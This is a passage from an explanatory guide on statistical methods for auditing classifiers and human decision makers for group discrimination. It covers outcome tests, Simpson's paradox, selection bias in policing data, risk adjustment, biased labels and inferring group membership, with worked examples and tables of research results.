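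The missing outcomes mattered little here. If the researchers had used only released defendants, their estimate of discrimination would have been 1.2 points lower. But judges released nearly three-quarters of the defendants in the New York data, and missing outcomes may matter more for an employer that accepts one applicant in fifty. The method also needs many decision makers, near-random assignment of cases to them, and records of who decided each case. When a single classifier makes every decision, there are no lenient and strict judges to compare. A company using one could get similar information by accepting some rejected applicants at random, although it would have to bear the losses from those who turned out badly.

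### What the decision maker is trying to do

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that outcomes at the cut-off would not always reveal a double standard, even if somebody could measure them. The discussion of infra-marginality assumes that they would.

In their model, a judge releases a defendant when the expected misconduct is no greater than the perceived benefit of release. That benefit depends on the burdens of detention, any error in the judge's predictions, and any racial preference. These burdens can vary between defendants of the same race. For example, a judge might accept more risk for someone with children, because detention would also harm the family.

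Suppose a judge releases parents up to a risk of 40% and everyone else up to a risk of 20%, whatever their race. Among defendants right at their cut-offs, 30 of the 40 black defendants are parents, compared with 10 of the 40 white defendants. These black defendants have an average risk of 35%, and the white defendants 25%. A researcher who doesn't know who has children would conclude that the judge favors black defendants. This could happen even if parenthood were equally common in both groups, because the averages depend on how many parents in each group have a risk close to 40%.

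Canay and colleagues prove that when such hidden factors affect the cut-off, the outcome test can find bias in an unbiased judge, miss bias in a biased one, or identify the wrong group as the victim. The test is valid if each judge's cut-off depends only on race and other facts that the researcher can see. Canay and colleagues apply this criticism to a 2018 study by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which used the assignment of bail judges to estimate outcomes for marginal defendants. Even if those estimates are correct, comparing them may not reveal bias.

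The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's work on algorithms, because they ask whether people who would behave the same way get the same recommendation, regardless of the reason for any difference. Canay and colleagues mention changing the definition of bias in this way as one way to get a valid test.

In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, a study of American disability insurance, Low and Pistaferri (2025) also warn that Becker's test may fail to detect discrimination. They argue that researchers need to specify the authority's goal and what it knows, and they stress the importance of independent data on the applicants.

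A classifier that ranks everybody by one score and applies one cut-off holds every group to the same standard, but its score may predict something other than the outcome the auditor can see. For example, a lender's classifier might predict profit and accept a higher risk of default on loans with higher interest rates. If one group applies for more of those loans, its borrowers will default more often, even at the cut-off, although the lender applies the same profit standard to everyone.

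## Other causes of differences in label rates

Label-rate gaps can also appear, disappear or reverse because of how an auditor groups the data, who is included in it, and how accurate the records are. The meaning of "bias" in each part of this section depends on the subject.

### Differences in base rates

Here, "bias" means that a model systematically overstates or understates a group's risk.

Unequal base rates can cause a label-rate gap on their own, and they can also make tests that use predictions and outcomes give misleading results. It is hard to tell when a result is misleading with real data, because nobody knows for certain whether the model is biased. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) therefore used simulations to which they added the bias themselves.

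They took defendants' traits from the COMPAS data and made 100 datasets with invented outcomes. Each defendant got a true risk of reoffending, an outcome drawn from that risk, and a predicted risk equal to the true one plus a little noise. The simulated model flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%. In each dataset, the researchers chose a protected group at random and changed the risks of a random subgroup within it. They made three kinds of change:

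- They raised the predicted risks and left the true ones alone, which is bias.
- They lowered the true risks and left the predictions alone, which is also bias.
- They moved both together, which changes the base rate without adding bias.

For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of both risks raises a defendant's risk from 40% to 52%. The model now flags this defendant, and its estimate is still correct.

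The researchers then ran four scans, each of which searches for the subgroup with the strongest evidence that the model overstates its risk. "Separation" scans compare predictions among people with the same outcome, as equalized odds does. "Sufficiency" scans compare outcomes among people with the same prediction, as the outcome test does. Each type can use either the numerical predictions or the yes-or-no flags. When only the base rates differed, the results were as follows:

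| Scan | Subgroup's base rate is higher | Subgroup's base rate is much lower |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, predictions | False alarm | No alarm |
| Separation, flags | False alarm | No alarm |
| Sufficiency, predictions | No alarm | Mostly no alarm |
| Sufficiency, flags | No alarm | False alarm |

Separation scans fail because a riskier subgroup has higher predictions even among members who don't reoffend. The sufficiency scan on flags fails because members of a low-risk subgroup tend to have lower risks than other people with the same flag, a problem known as infra-marginality.

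(An auditor who cares about equalized odds would not call the separation scans' results false alarms. The error rates really do differ, and the scans are only wrong about the reason.)

All four scans located the planted biases more accurately than two older methods did, and the scans that used numerical predictions generally did best. An auditor who can get those predictions should therefore compare the outcomes of people with equal predicted risk. An outsider with just label rates and base rates can use only the straight-line test. The simulations favored the scans, however, because the outcomes were recorded without error and the planted biases had the form that the scans are designed to detect.

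### Pooling

In this section, "bias" means a failure of demographic parity. The question is whether to check for it in all the data together or in each part separately.

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked for the departments responsible and found that few of them favored men. The figures for the six largest departments show why:

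| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 14 percentage points lower. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

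Pooling can also hide a gap. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 80% of men and 70% of women at its city branch, and 40% of men and 30% of women at its rural branch. If half of the men and three-quarters of the women apply in the city, the classifier approves 60% of each group overall, even though women's approval rate is 10 points lower than men's at both branches. Pooling has hidden gaps in real hiring data too.

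Differences in accuracy can average out in the same way. Boxer and colleagues scanned the real COMPAS scores and found that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for older and younger defendants overall. But among men with at most five prior offenses, those aged 25 or over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores.

A simple check is to compute each group's label rate in every department, then average the rates using the same weights for both groups. At Berkeley, weighting by each department's total number of applicants gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Most of that difference comes from department A, so the averages should appear beside the table of department rates.

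Holding department constant is right if the issue is how each admissions committee treated its applicants. But a university also decides how many places each department has. If it gave fewer places to the subjects women preferred, comparing applicants within departments would hide that disadvantage. Similarly, if a classifier sorts people into streams and applies a different standard in each, comparing people within streams would hide the disadvantage to a group that is sorted more often into the stricter ones.

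### Who gets into the data

Many classifiers assess only people who have already been selected. A risk tool used after arrest, for instance, scores only the people police chose to arrest. If those choices were biased, meaning that police treated people differently because of their race, the tool's label rates can be misleading about whether the tool itself is biased.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, studied this problem in research on police violence. Police records cover the people officers stop, but not the people they see and leave alone. Suppose officers observe 400 white and 400 minority civilians. In each group, 100 are committing a serious crime and 300 are doing something trivial. Officers stop everyone committing a serious crime, but they stop only the minority civilians doing something trivial. They use force in 20% of the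 serious stops and 4% of the trivial ones, regardless of the person's race.

| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians observed | 400 | 400 |
| Civilians stopped | 100 | 400 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 32 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 8% |
| Force per civilian observed | 5% | 8% |

Officers used force on 12 minority civilians in stops they would never have made if the person were white, yet the stop records make officers seem much readier to use force on white people. Controlling for more details of the stop may not help, because two stops with the same recorded details can still differ in how much threat the officer saw.

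To correct the comparison, an analyst needs to know ρ, the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The analyst must also assume that officers record all uses of force, that they never stop a white person in circumstances where they would ignore a minority one, and that they meet both groups in comparable situations once recorded details are taken into account. The rate of discriminatory force per minority stop is then

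minority rate − (1 − ρ) × white rate

In the example, ρ is 300 / 400 = 75%, so the result is 8% − 0.25 × 20% = 3%. This is the correct rate, 12 of the 400 stops.

Knox and colleagues estimated that 39% of uses of force against black and Hispanic civilians in New York City between 2003 and 2013 were discriminatory. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops would have put the figure at 10%. Most of the increase follows from the formula. A figure of 10% means the white rate is nine-tenths of the minority rate. With a ρ of 0.32, the article's value for black civilians, the discriminatory share becomes 1 − 0.68 × 0.9, or 39%.

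The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ρ, which can't be estimated from stop records. The researchers based their values on earlier studies of New York. They later published a *Corrigendum* about the values of ρ used for one table of estimates, and an *Erratum* about their description of a result in that table for Hispanic civilians. The general point holds for any reasonable value of ρ, but the exact percentages are less certain.

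Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that bias in a first step doesn't always prevent researchers from studying bias in a second. Their example is a prosecutor who reads the files of arrested people and decides whom to charge. The police may have discriminated in making the arrests, but a researcher can still ask whether the prosecutor would have treated the same files differently if they had listed a different race for the suspects.

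This is possible when the data include every factor that influences the charging decision and differs between the groups, and when each type of case includes suspects of both races. The researcher compares charging rates within each type of case and averages the differences with common weights, as in the Berkeley calculation. In a simulation with biased arrests, this method recovered the prosecutor's true level of discrimination when the researchers used everything in the file, but failed when they left out the officer's report.

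The approach of Gaebler and colleagues answers a narrow question. If officers exaggerate in their reports on black suspects, a prosecutor who takes all reports at face value does not discriminate by this measure. Knox's team was mainly interested in the combined effect of the stop and what follows it, and *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) also considers such a combined effect. Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force is a hard case for their approach, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and usually sees the person's race before either decision.

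The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. When the second decision maker is a classifier, it can't react to anything outside its inputs, so an auditor who has those inputs can meet the first condition. An outsider who has only label rates can't, and the warning about stop records then applies in full. The best remedy is to find out about the earlier step. Knox's group shows that counting all the minority and white civilians whom officers encounter, in each type of situation, would be enough to estimate the combined effect.

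### Adjusting for too little or too much

An auditor who has data on individuals would naturally respond to these problems by comparing people from different groups who are otherwise alike, but must decide which characteristics to match. In this part, "bias" means that people of equal risk or merit get different decisions depending on their group, whether or not anyone intends it.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants, regardless of group. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B have high incomes, the lender approves 62% of group A and 38% of group B. The 24-point gap disappears when an auditor compares people with similar incomes. If income predicts repayment, an auditor who ignored it would mistake the gap for bias in the lender's decisions, an error called omitted-variable bias.

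But adjusting for income would also remove the gap if income had nothing to do with repayment. The adjustment would then hide a real problem, an error known as included-variable bias. The approval rates alone don't show whether income is related to repayment.

The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for some jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court found this requirement unlawful because it disproportionately excluded black workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues build a small model of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. In one version, there are equal numbers of black and white employees with the same distribution of experience, and 30% of the black employees and 70% of the white employees have diplomas. Only employees with diplomas can be promoted, and their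 chance of promotion rises evenly from zero for the least experienced to 100% for the most experienced.

The company then promotes 15% of its black employees and 35% of its white ones. An auditor who compares employees with equal experience finds the full 20-point gap, but one who also matches them on diplomas finds no gap, even though the diploma rule is the only source of the bias.

Sorting every trait into "justified" and "unjustified" is rarely this easy, since most traits say at least a little about a person's merit. Jung's team avoids the sorting with a method called risk-adjusted regression:

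1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon. The estimates come from people whose outcomes are known, in this case those whom police frisked.
2. Compare decisions between groups, adjusting only for this estimated risk.
3. Work out how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the result.

The second step fits an equation of the form

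log-odds of the decision = group term + function of estimated risk

and the difference between two groups' terms measures the disparity. A trait can now excuse a gap only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In the Griggs model, a diploma that says nothing about job performance would not affect the estimates, so the adjustment would leave the gap in place.

The researchers applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Before any adjustment, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. Adjusting for everything on record cut this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting for risk alone instead raised it to about 2, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be carrying weapons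 (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% for black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

Much of the difference between 1.2 and 2 comes from traits like "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. A simulation supports this reading. In simulated stops where race had no direct influence on frisks but officers relied on such poor signs of risk, the true odds ratios were 1.6 for black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The full adjustment showed almost no disparity, but the risk adjustment recovered the true ratios.

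An officer may notice things that are not recorded. The New York disparities remained even when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that triples the odds of both a frisk and a weapon. A newer version of the third step, by Jung and colleagues, makes fewer assumptions. The analyst assumes a limit on the average error in the estimated risks, then calculates the largest and smallest disparities consistent with this limit and the known outcomes.

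Risk-adjusted regression gives one number, which can hide how a disparity changes with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. The method also assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for a decision. Allowing standards to vary by location lowered the odds ratio for Hispanic people from 1.9 to 1.6, while the ratio for black people stayed at about 2.

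*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) argues that adjusting for risk can excuse too much of the difference between groups. In its example, everyone in group A has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in group B has a 49% chance. A cut-off of 50% flags all of group A and none of group B, so the false positive rates are 100% and 0%. Risk-adjusted regression treats the two-point difference in risk as fully justifying this gap.

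They would instead allow a difference in false positive rates of at most λ times the difference in average risk among people who don't reoffend. Accepting the result for groups A and B would require a λ of at least 50. If the risks were 99% and 1%, a λ of about 1.02 would be enough. Setting λ to zero requires equal false positive rates, and a very large λ comes close to risk-adjusted regression. The auditor has to choose λ by weighing the harm of wrong decisions against the harm of unequal error rates. This choice makes the disagreement about values explicit but doesn't settle it.

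The same problem arises with the Home Office tool. Couples of some nationalities may get more red ratings because they have larger age differences, one of the tool's known criteria. An analyst who compared only couples with similar age differences might find no gap between nationalities. That would rule out bias only if a large age difference really is a sign of a sham marriage and the tool gives it the right weight.

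### Biased records of the truth

Risk adjustment, error rates and the outcome test all rely on recorded outcomes. If the records are skewed, a classifier can pass all three tests and still be biased. In this part, "bias" means a difference in how well the classifier's labels or scores match the truth rather than the records.

The best-known example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. It predicted cost well for both black and white patients. But black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same predicted cost, because the health system spends less on black patients than on equally sick white patients.

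The program automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and 17.7% of those patients were black. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

A simpler example shows how this makes an audit fail. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups need extra care. Of those who need it, 90% in the first group and 60% in the second have high medical costs. Nobody who doesn't need extra care has high costs. A classifier that predicts high cost perfectly will label 27% of the first group and 18% of the second as high-cost.

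| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-label rate | 27% | 18% |
| Base rate according to costs | 27% | 18% |
| True positive rate according to costs | 100% | 100% |
| Base rate of actual need | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate for actual need | 90% | 60% |

The classifier makes no mistakes when judged against the cost records, so a difference in base rates fully explains the gap in label rates. But it misses 10% of the people who are actually in need in one group and 40% in the other.

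Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, show that corrections can make this worse. They trained a model to predict cost without using patients' race, on 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and black patients had more chronic conditions.

An auditor who trusted the cost records would conclude that the model scored black patients too high. The usual fix is to let the model use race so that it can predict cost accurately for each group. The researchers tried this and examined patients at the 55th percentile of scores, above which a patient could be considered for the program. The two groups' costs there became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened because the model had become better at predicting cost, which was itself an unfair measure.

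They recommend testing the classifier against a second measure of the truth that is less likely to be skewed, such as chronic conditions in this case. If that measure depends on a person's group only through the true outcome, then groups that differ on it at equal scores must also differ on the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can mask a real one. In Mhasawade and colleagues' simulations, the noisier of two unbiased measures showed a smaller violation.

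Statistics alone can't determine which measure to trust, so someone still has to decide. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure, because people with fewer doctor visits get fewer diagnoses. In this case, that would make the study's finding an underestimate.

Biased records can also push a group's label rate up. When a model uses arrests to stand in for crimes, it overestimates the risk posed by people in heavily policed areas. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, concludes that it can then be better to withhold information from the model. If two people have identical criminal records, the one in the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes, since more of them would have led to arrest, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighborhood in the model therefore raises that person's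 predicted risk when it should lower it. The paper's rule is to leave out a trait if, with the other traits held fixed, it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded outcome (arrest) and the true one (crime).

### Uneven information

A lack of information can widen the gap in label rates between groups, even when the records are accurate and every group has the same cut-off. "Bias" here means a violation of equalized odds.

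Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains how this happens. A lender that knows little about an applicant does best to guess something close to the average for similar people. If the groups differ on average, and traits such as income and debt reflect that difference, the guesses will be drawn toward each group's own average. This happens even if the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group. In Reich's model, a person's expected score is

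(1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability

where "ability" means the ability to repay, and γ is the share of the variation in ability that the scores capture. A γ of 1 means perfect information.

Suppose the average ability is 45 in one group and 55 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Anyone above 50 would repay, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above 50. If γ is 0.25, an applicant with a true ability of 60 can expect a score of about 49 in the first group and 56 in the second. The approval rates change as follows:

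| | Group averaging 45 | Group averaging 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 31% | 69% |
| Approved with perfect information | 31% | 69% |
| Approved when γ is 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| Approved among those who would repay | 32% | 91% |
| Approved among those who would not | 9% | 68% |

The last two rows also assume γ = 0.25. Poor information widens the label-rate gap from 38 to 68 points, even though the scores are the best possible estimates and the lender applies the same standard to everyone.

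With a stricter cut-off, the disparity can shrink when measured by the gap but grow when measured by the impact ratio. At a cut-off of 65, the approval rates would be 2.3% and 15.9% with perfect information, and about 0.003% and 2.3% with a γ of 0.25. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the impact ratio drops from 0.14 to about 0.001.

Reich found the same pattern in American survey data, using assets, debts and income to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. People with no more than a high school education had lower true and false positive rates at every cut-off, even though education was not an input to the model.

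Reich also proves that the group with the lower average can have an equal or higher true positive rate only if its share of the approvals exceeds its share of the people who would repay, or if the lender's decisions about it are more accurate than those about the other group. Meeting the first condition usually means lowering the cut-off, for everyone or for that group. Reich prefers the second, which a lender can pursue by collecting more data on that group, and calls this approach "affirmative information". With perfect information about the first group in the example, the lender would approve everyone in it who would repay, raising its approval rate from 16% to 31%.

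Disadvantaged groups often have thinner records, which causes gaps in label rates even when the averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 50, but γ is 0.81 for the well-documented group and 0.25 for the group with thin records. At a cut-off of 65, the lender approves about 5% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. At a cut-off of 35, it approves about 95% and 99.9%. The group with thin records therefore gets the label less often when few people get it and slightly more often when nearly everyone does.

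This gives an outsider a rough check if the system publishes several risk bands rather than just a yes or no. The classifier probably has little information about a group that is rare in both the highest and lowest bands. A group whose scores the classifier simply lowers would be rare in the highest bands and common in the lowest.

The check works less well when the classifier treats missing information as evidence for or against a person. If a file shows no earlier loans, for instance, the applicant may never have borrowed, or a lender may not have reported the loan. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied records that omit more about some groups than others without marking what is missing. They found that these omissions typically increased disparities in real data, and that standard methods for handling missing data typically failed to correct the problem.

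## Errors in knowing who belongs to which group

The comparisons so far require the auditor to know each person's group. The Home Office knew the nationalities of the couples it rated, but many organizations have no record of people's race. As Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), American credit card and car loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, yet can't require applicants to state it. Auditors then have to infer groups from names, addresses or photographs, or rely on the people who volunteer the information. In this section, "bias" means a failure of demographic parity unless otherwise stated.

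### How wrong guesses shrink a gap

Suppose a classifier gives the label to a share p of group A and a share q of group B. An auditor guesses everyone's group. Of the people in inferred group A, a share a really belong to A, and of those in inferred group B, a share b really belong to B. Suppose also that wrong guesses are unrelated to the label within each true group, so members of A get the label at rate p whether or not the auditor guessed their group correctly, and members of B get it at rate q. Each inferred group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

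rate in inferred group A = a × p + (1 − a) × q

rate in inferred group B = (1 − b) × p + b × q

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.9, true rates of 40% and 30% appear as 38% and 31%, so a ten-point gap looks like seven. If a and b add up to 1, the guesses carry no information and the measured gap disappears.

The observed gap can be much smaller than the true one even when most guesses about group membership are right. Suppose an auditor correctly guesses 90% of each group, and group A is only 10% of the population. Out of 100 people, the auditor puts nine members of A and nine members of B into inferred group A, so only half of that inferred group belongs to A (a = 0.5). About 99% of inferred group B belongs to B (b = 0.99). With these values, the observed gap is about half the true one.

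An auditor who knows a and b can divide the observed gap by (a + b − 1) to recover the true gap. The auditor can estimate a and b from a modest sample of people whose groups are known. Checking the true groups of about 250 people from inferred group A and 140 from inferred group B would put a between 0.75 and 0.85 and b between 0.85 and 0.95. An observed gap of 7 points would then imply a true gap between 8.8 and 11.7 points, leaving aside sampling error in the 7 points.

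Dividing the gap to correct for errors in group membership also divides its standard error by the same factor, so z doesn't change and the evidence is no stronger. If the factor is 0.7, an auditor needs about twice as many people to make up for these errors.

### Guessing from names and addresses

The best-known method for inferring race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives:

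P(group | surname, address) is proportional to P(group) × P(surname | group) × P(address | group)

Suppose the population is 20% group B and 80% group A, so the odds that a random person belongs to B are 1 to 4. If a surname is three times as common in B as in A, the odds for someone with that name become 3 to 4. If members of B are also twice as likely as members of A to live in that person's neighborhood, the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Multiplying these ratios assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each group.

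An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. The threshold estimator assigns each person to a single group if the probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops everyone whose group is too uncertain. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in every group. The person in the example would count as 0.6 of a member of B and 0.4 of a member of A. If wᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to a group, and yᵢ is 1 if that person gets the label and 0 otherwise, the group's estimated label rate is

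Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a large auto lender. Researchers then found that the method seemed to overstate disparities. Chen and colleagues tried to explain why, since the simplest theory predicts that errors in assigning people to groups make disparities look smaller.

### When wrong guesses depend on the label

This is because names and addresses are often related to the label as well as to race. Suppose a richer neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only the addresses assigns everybody in the richer neighborhood to A and everybody in the poorer one to B, so a and b are both 0.7. The table shows the result for four lenders, the top two of which are Chen and colleagues' examples. A positive gap favors group A.

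| Approval rates, richer neighborhood | Approval rates, poorer neighborhood | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| A 60%, B 90% | A 30%, B 60% | −18 points | 18 points | 7 points |
| A 80%, B 70% | A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

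In the top row, the lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one. The 30 members of B whom the auditor mistakes for members of A all get loans, and the 30 members of A mistaken for members of B are all rejected. Both kinds of mistake widen the estimated gap. The attenuation formula predicts 16 points, but the threshold estimator gives 100. In the third row, the lender favors group B by 18 points, but the threshold estimator gives an 18-point gap in favor of group A.

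The attenuation formula works when members of the same group get the label equally often, whatever their name or address. The weighted estimator works when people with the same name and address get the label equally often, whatever their group. That second condition holds in the top row, so the weighted estimate is exactly right there. If the lender favors A among neighbors, as in the bottom row, weighting understates the gap, because it splits each neighborhood's approvals between the groups as if neighbors had equal chances. If the lender favors B among neighbors, weighting makes the result look too favorable to A.

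The condition for weighting holds if the auditor uses all of the classifier's inputs to infer group probabilities and those probabilities are accurate, because people with identical inputs get identical labels, but outside auditors rarely have all the inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race using only the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimator understated them.

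The overstatement arose mainly because the threshold estimator could identify black and Hispanic applicants only in tracts where most residents belonged to the applicant's own group, and lenders approved them less often there. The overstatement grew as the researchers raised the cut-off from 50% to 90%, which excluded 63% of applicants instead of 6.5%. The weighted estimator failed because, in most places, lenders approved white applicants more often than their black and Hispanic neighbors.

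The error was smaller with the 50% cut-off because two opposing errors partly canceled out. That may not happen with other data, so these results don't make 50% a good cut-off in general. If an auditor has good reason to think that lenders favor white applicants among neighbors, the weighted estimate is more useful because it should then be too low.

### The most accurate guesses can be the wrong ones

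Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that building the most accurate group classifier possible can make an auditor's estimate of bias worse. They define bias as a gap in true positive rates, so they compare only people for whom the label is true.

In the most extreme example, the best available clue to a person's group is a single yes-or-no trait, which matches the group for two-thirds of people. The classifier gives the label to exactly the people who have this trait. Its true positive rate is 50% in both groups, so there is no bias. An auditor who guessed groups by tossing a coin would correctly find no gap, but one who guesses from the trait finds that everybody in one inferred group gets the label and nobody in the other does, an apparent gap of 100 percentage points.

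The problem is milder in real data. The researchers trained a model to predict income on the Adult census data, then estimated its gap in true positive rates between men and women, using seven other models to infer sex. The true gap was 11.5 percentage points. The most accurate sex model, at about 84.5% accuracy, gave an estimate of 12.4 points, and another, at 83.8%, gave 20.5. The least accurate, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points.

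In a simpler case, wrong guesses about group are unrelated to the label. The observed gap is then the true gap times a "distortion factor", which is (a + b − 1) calculated among people for whom the label is true. If the two groups are equally large, the factor for a given number of mistakes is highest when they all fall on one group. Suppose the auditor misclassifies 20% of each group. Then a and b are both 0.8, and the factor is 0.6. If the auditor instead misclassifies 40% of group A and nobody in group B, the total number of mistakes is the same, but inferred group A contains only real members of A. Now a is 1, b is 0.71, and the factor is 0.71. A group classifier with equal error rates therefore hides more of the gap in this case, even though it may seem fairer.

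### What a small sample with known groups can add

Without records that include both a person's group and their label, an auditor may be able to say very little about the gap between groups. In 2020, Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou showed how to calculate the full range of gaps consistent with data from separate sources. In the second row of the lending table, for example, the lender approves 73% of applicants in the richer neighborhood and 27% in the poorer one. Given only these rates and the makeup of each neighborhood, the true gap could be anywhere from −14 to 94 percentage points. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

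A sample of applicants whose groups are known would narrow the range. Suppose each neighborhood has many thousands of applicants in the same proportions, and the auditor learns the race of 100 approved applicants in each. If the racial shares in the samples match the true shares, their 95% intervals narrow the range to between −6 and 28 points. With 1,000 approved applicants in each neighborhood, the range is 4 to 16 points. This method works whether or not wrong guesses about race depend on the label, provided the samples are random.

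Awasthi and colleagues used such a sample to estimate the distortion factor, then divided by it. They trained a model to predict whether English and German soccer players earn more than the median wage, and inferred nationality from players' names. The model's true positive rates for the two nationalities differed by 14 points on average, and the uncorrected estimate of this difference was off by 8.3 points. Correcting it using the known nationalities of 100 players reduced the error to 5.4 points. Using those 100 players alone, without inferring anyone's nationality, gave an average error of 8.4 points.

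The correction helped because a name adds little information about a player's wage once nationality is known. On the Adult data, where wrong guesses of sex did depend on the label, the correction made the estimate worse. For such cases, the researchers suggest looking up the true group of the people whose inferred group is most uncertain, and using the guesses for everyone else. On the Adult data, this needed far fewer look-ups than choosing people at random. It isn't guaranteed to work, though, because confident guesses can also be wrong in ways that depend on the label.

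### Estimating shares without classifying individuals

A label-rate gap depends on how many members of each group got the label, so an auditor doesn't need to know which individuals they were. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, build on this using quantification, a set of methods for estimating what share of a population belongs to a category. They estimate each group's share among the people who got the label, and separately among those who didn't. The group's label rate is then

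(its share of those with the label × overall label rate) / its share of everyone

One of the methods applies the rate identity to the group classifier. If the group classifier recognizes a share t of women and mistakes a share f of men for women, then

true share of women = (inferred share − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a bank approves 300 of 1,000 applicants, t is 85% and f is 15%. The group classifier labels 43% of the approved applicants and 57% of the rejected ones as women. The formula corrects these shares to 40% and 60%, so the bank approved 120 of 540 women and 180 of 460 men. The gap in approval rates is 17 percentage points, whereas the uncorrected shares would give 12.

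The researchers estimate the error rates for guesses about group membership separately for people with and without the label, so the rates can differ between the two. This requires a sample of people whose groups are known and whom the classifier under audit has labeled. A company can arrange this more easily than an outsider can.

The method they recommend, SLD, starts with each person's probability of belonging to a group, estimated from the sample. It averages these probabilities to estimate the group's share, adjusts everyone's probability to fit the new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. They compared it with the threshold and weighted estimators on three datasets, inferring sex in the Adult and credit card data and race in the COMPAS data. In one test, the sample resembled the population. In another, they changed one group's share among people with or without the label,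 sometimes drastically. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points. The last column shows the error from assuming the population has the same group shares as the sample.

| Test | Threshold | Weighted | SLD | Sample shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, similar sample | 12.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, similar sample | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Credit card, similar sample | 17.7 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
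| Adult, changed population | 38.2 | 29.9 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| COMPAS, changed population | 54.1 | 33.7 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| Credit card, changed population | 34.5 | 32.5 | 19.0 | 33.4 |

When the sample is representative, inference improves accuracy very little, because the sample's own figures are about as accurate as the best estimate. SLD is much better when the population has changed, but its errors of 17 and 19 points on two of the datasets are larger than many gaps an auditor would want to detect. The changes in these tests also suited SLD, because they altered the size of each group but not what its members were like.

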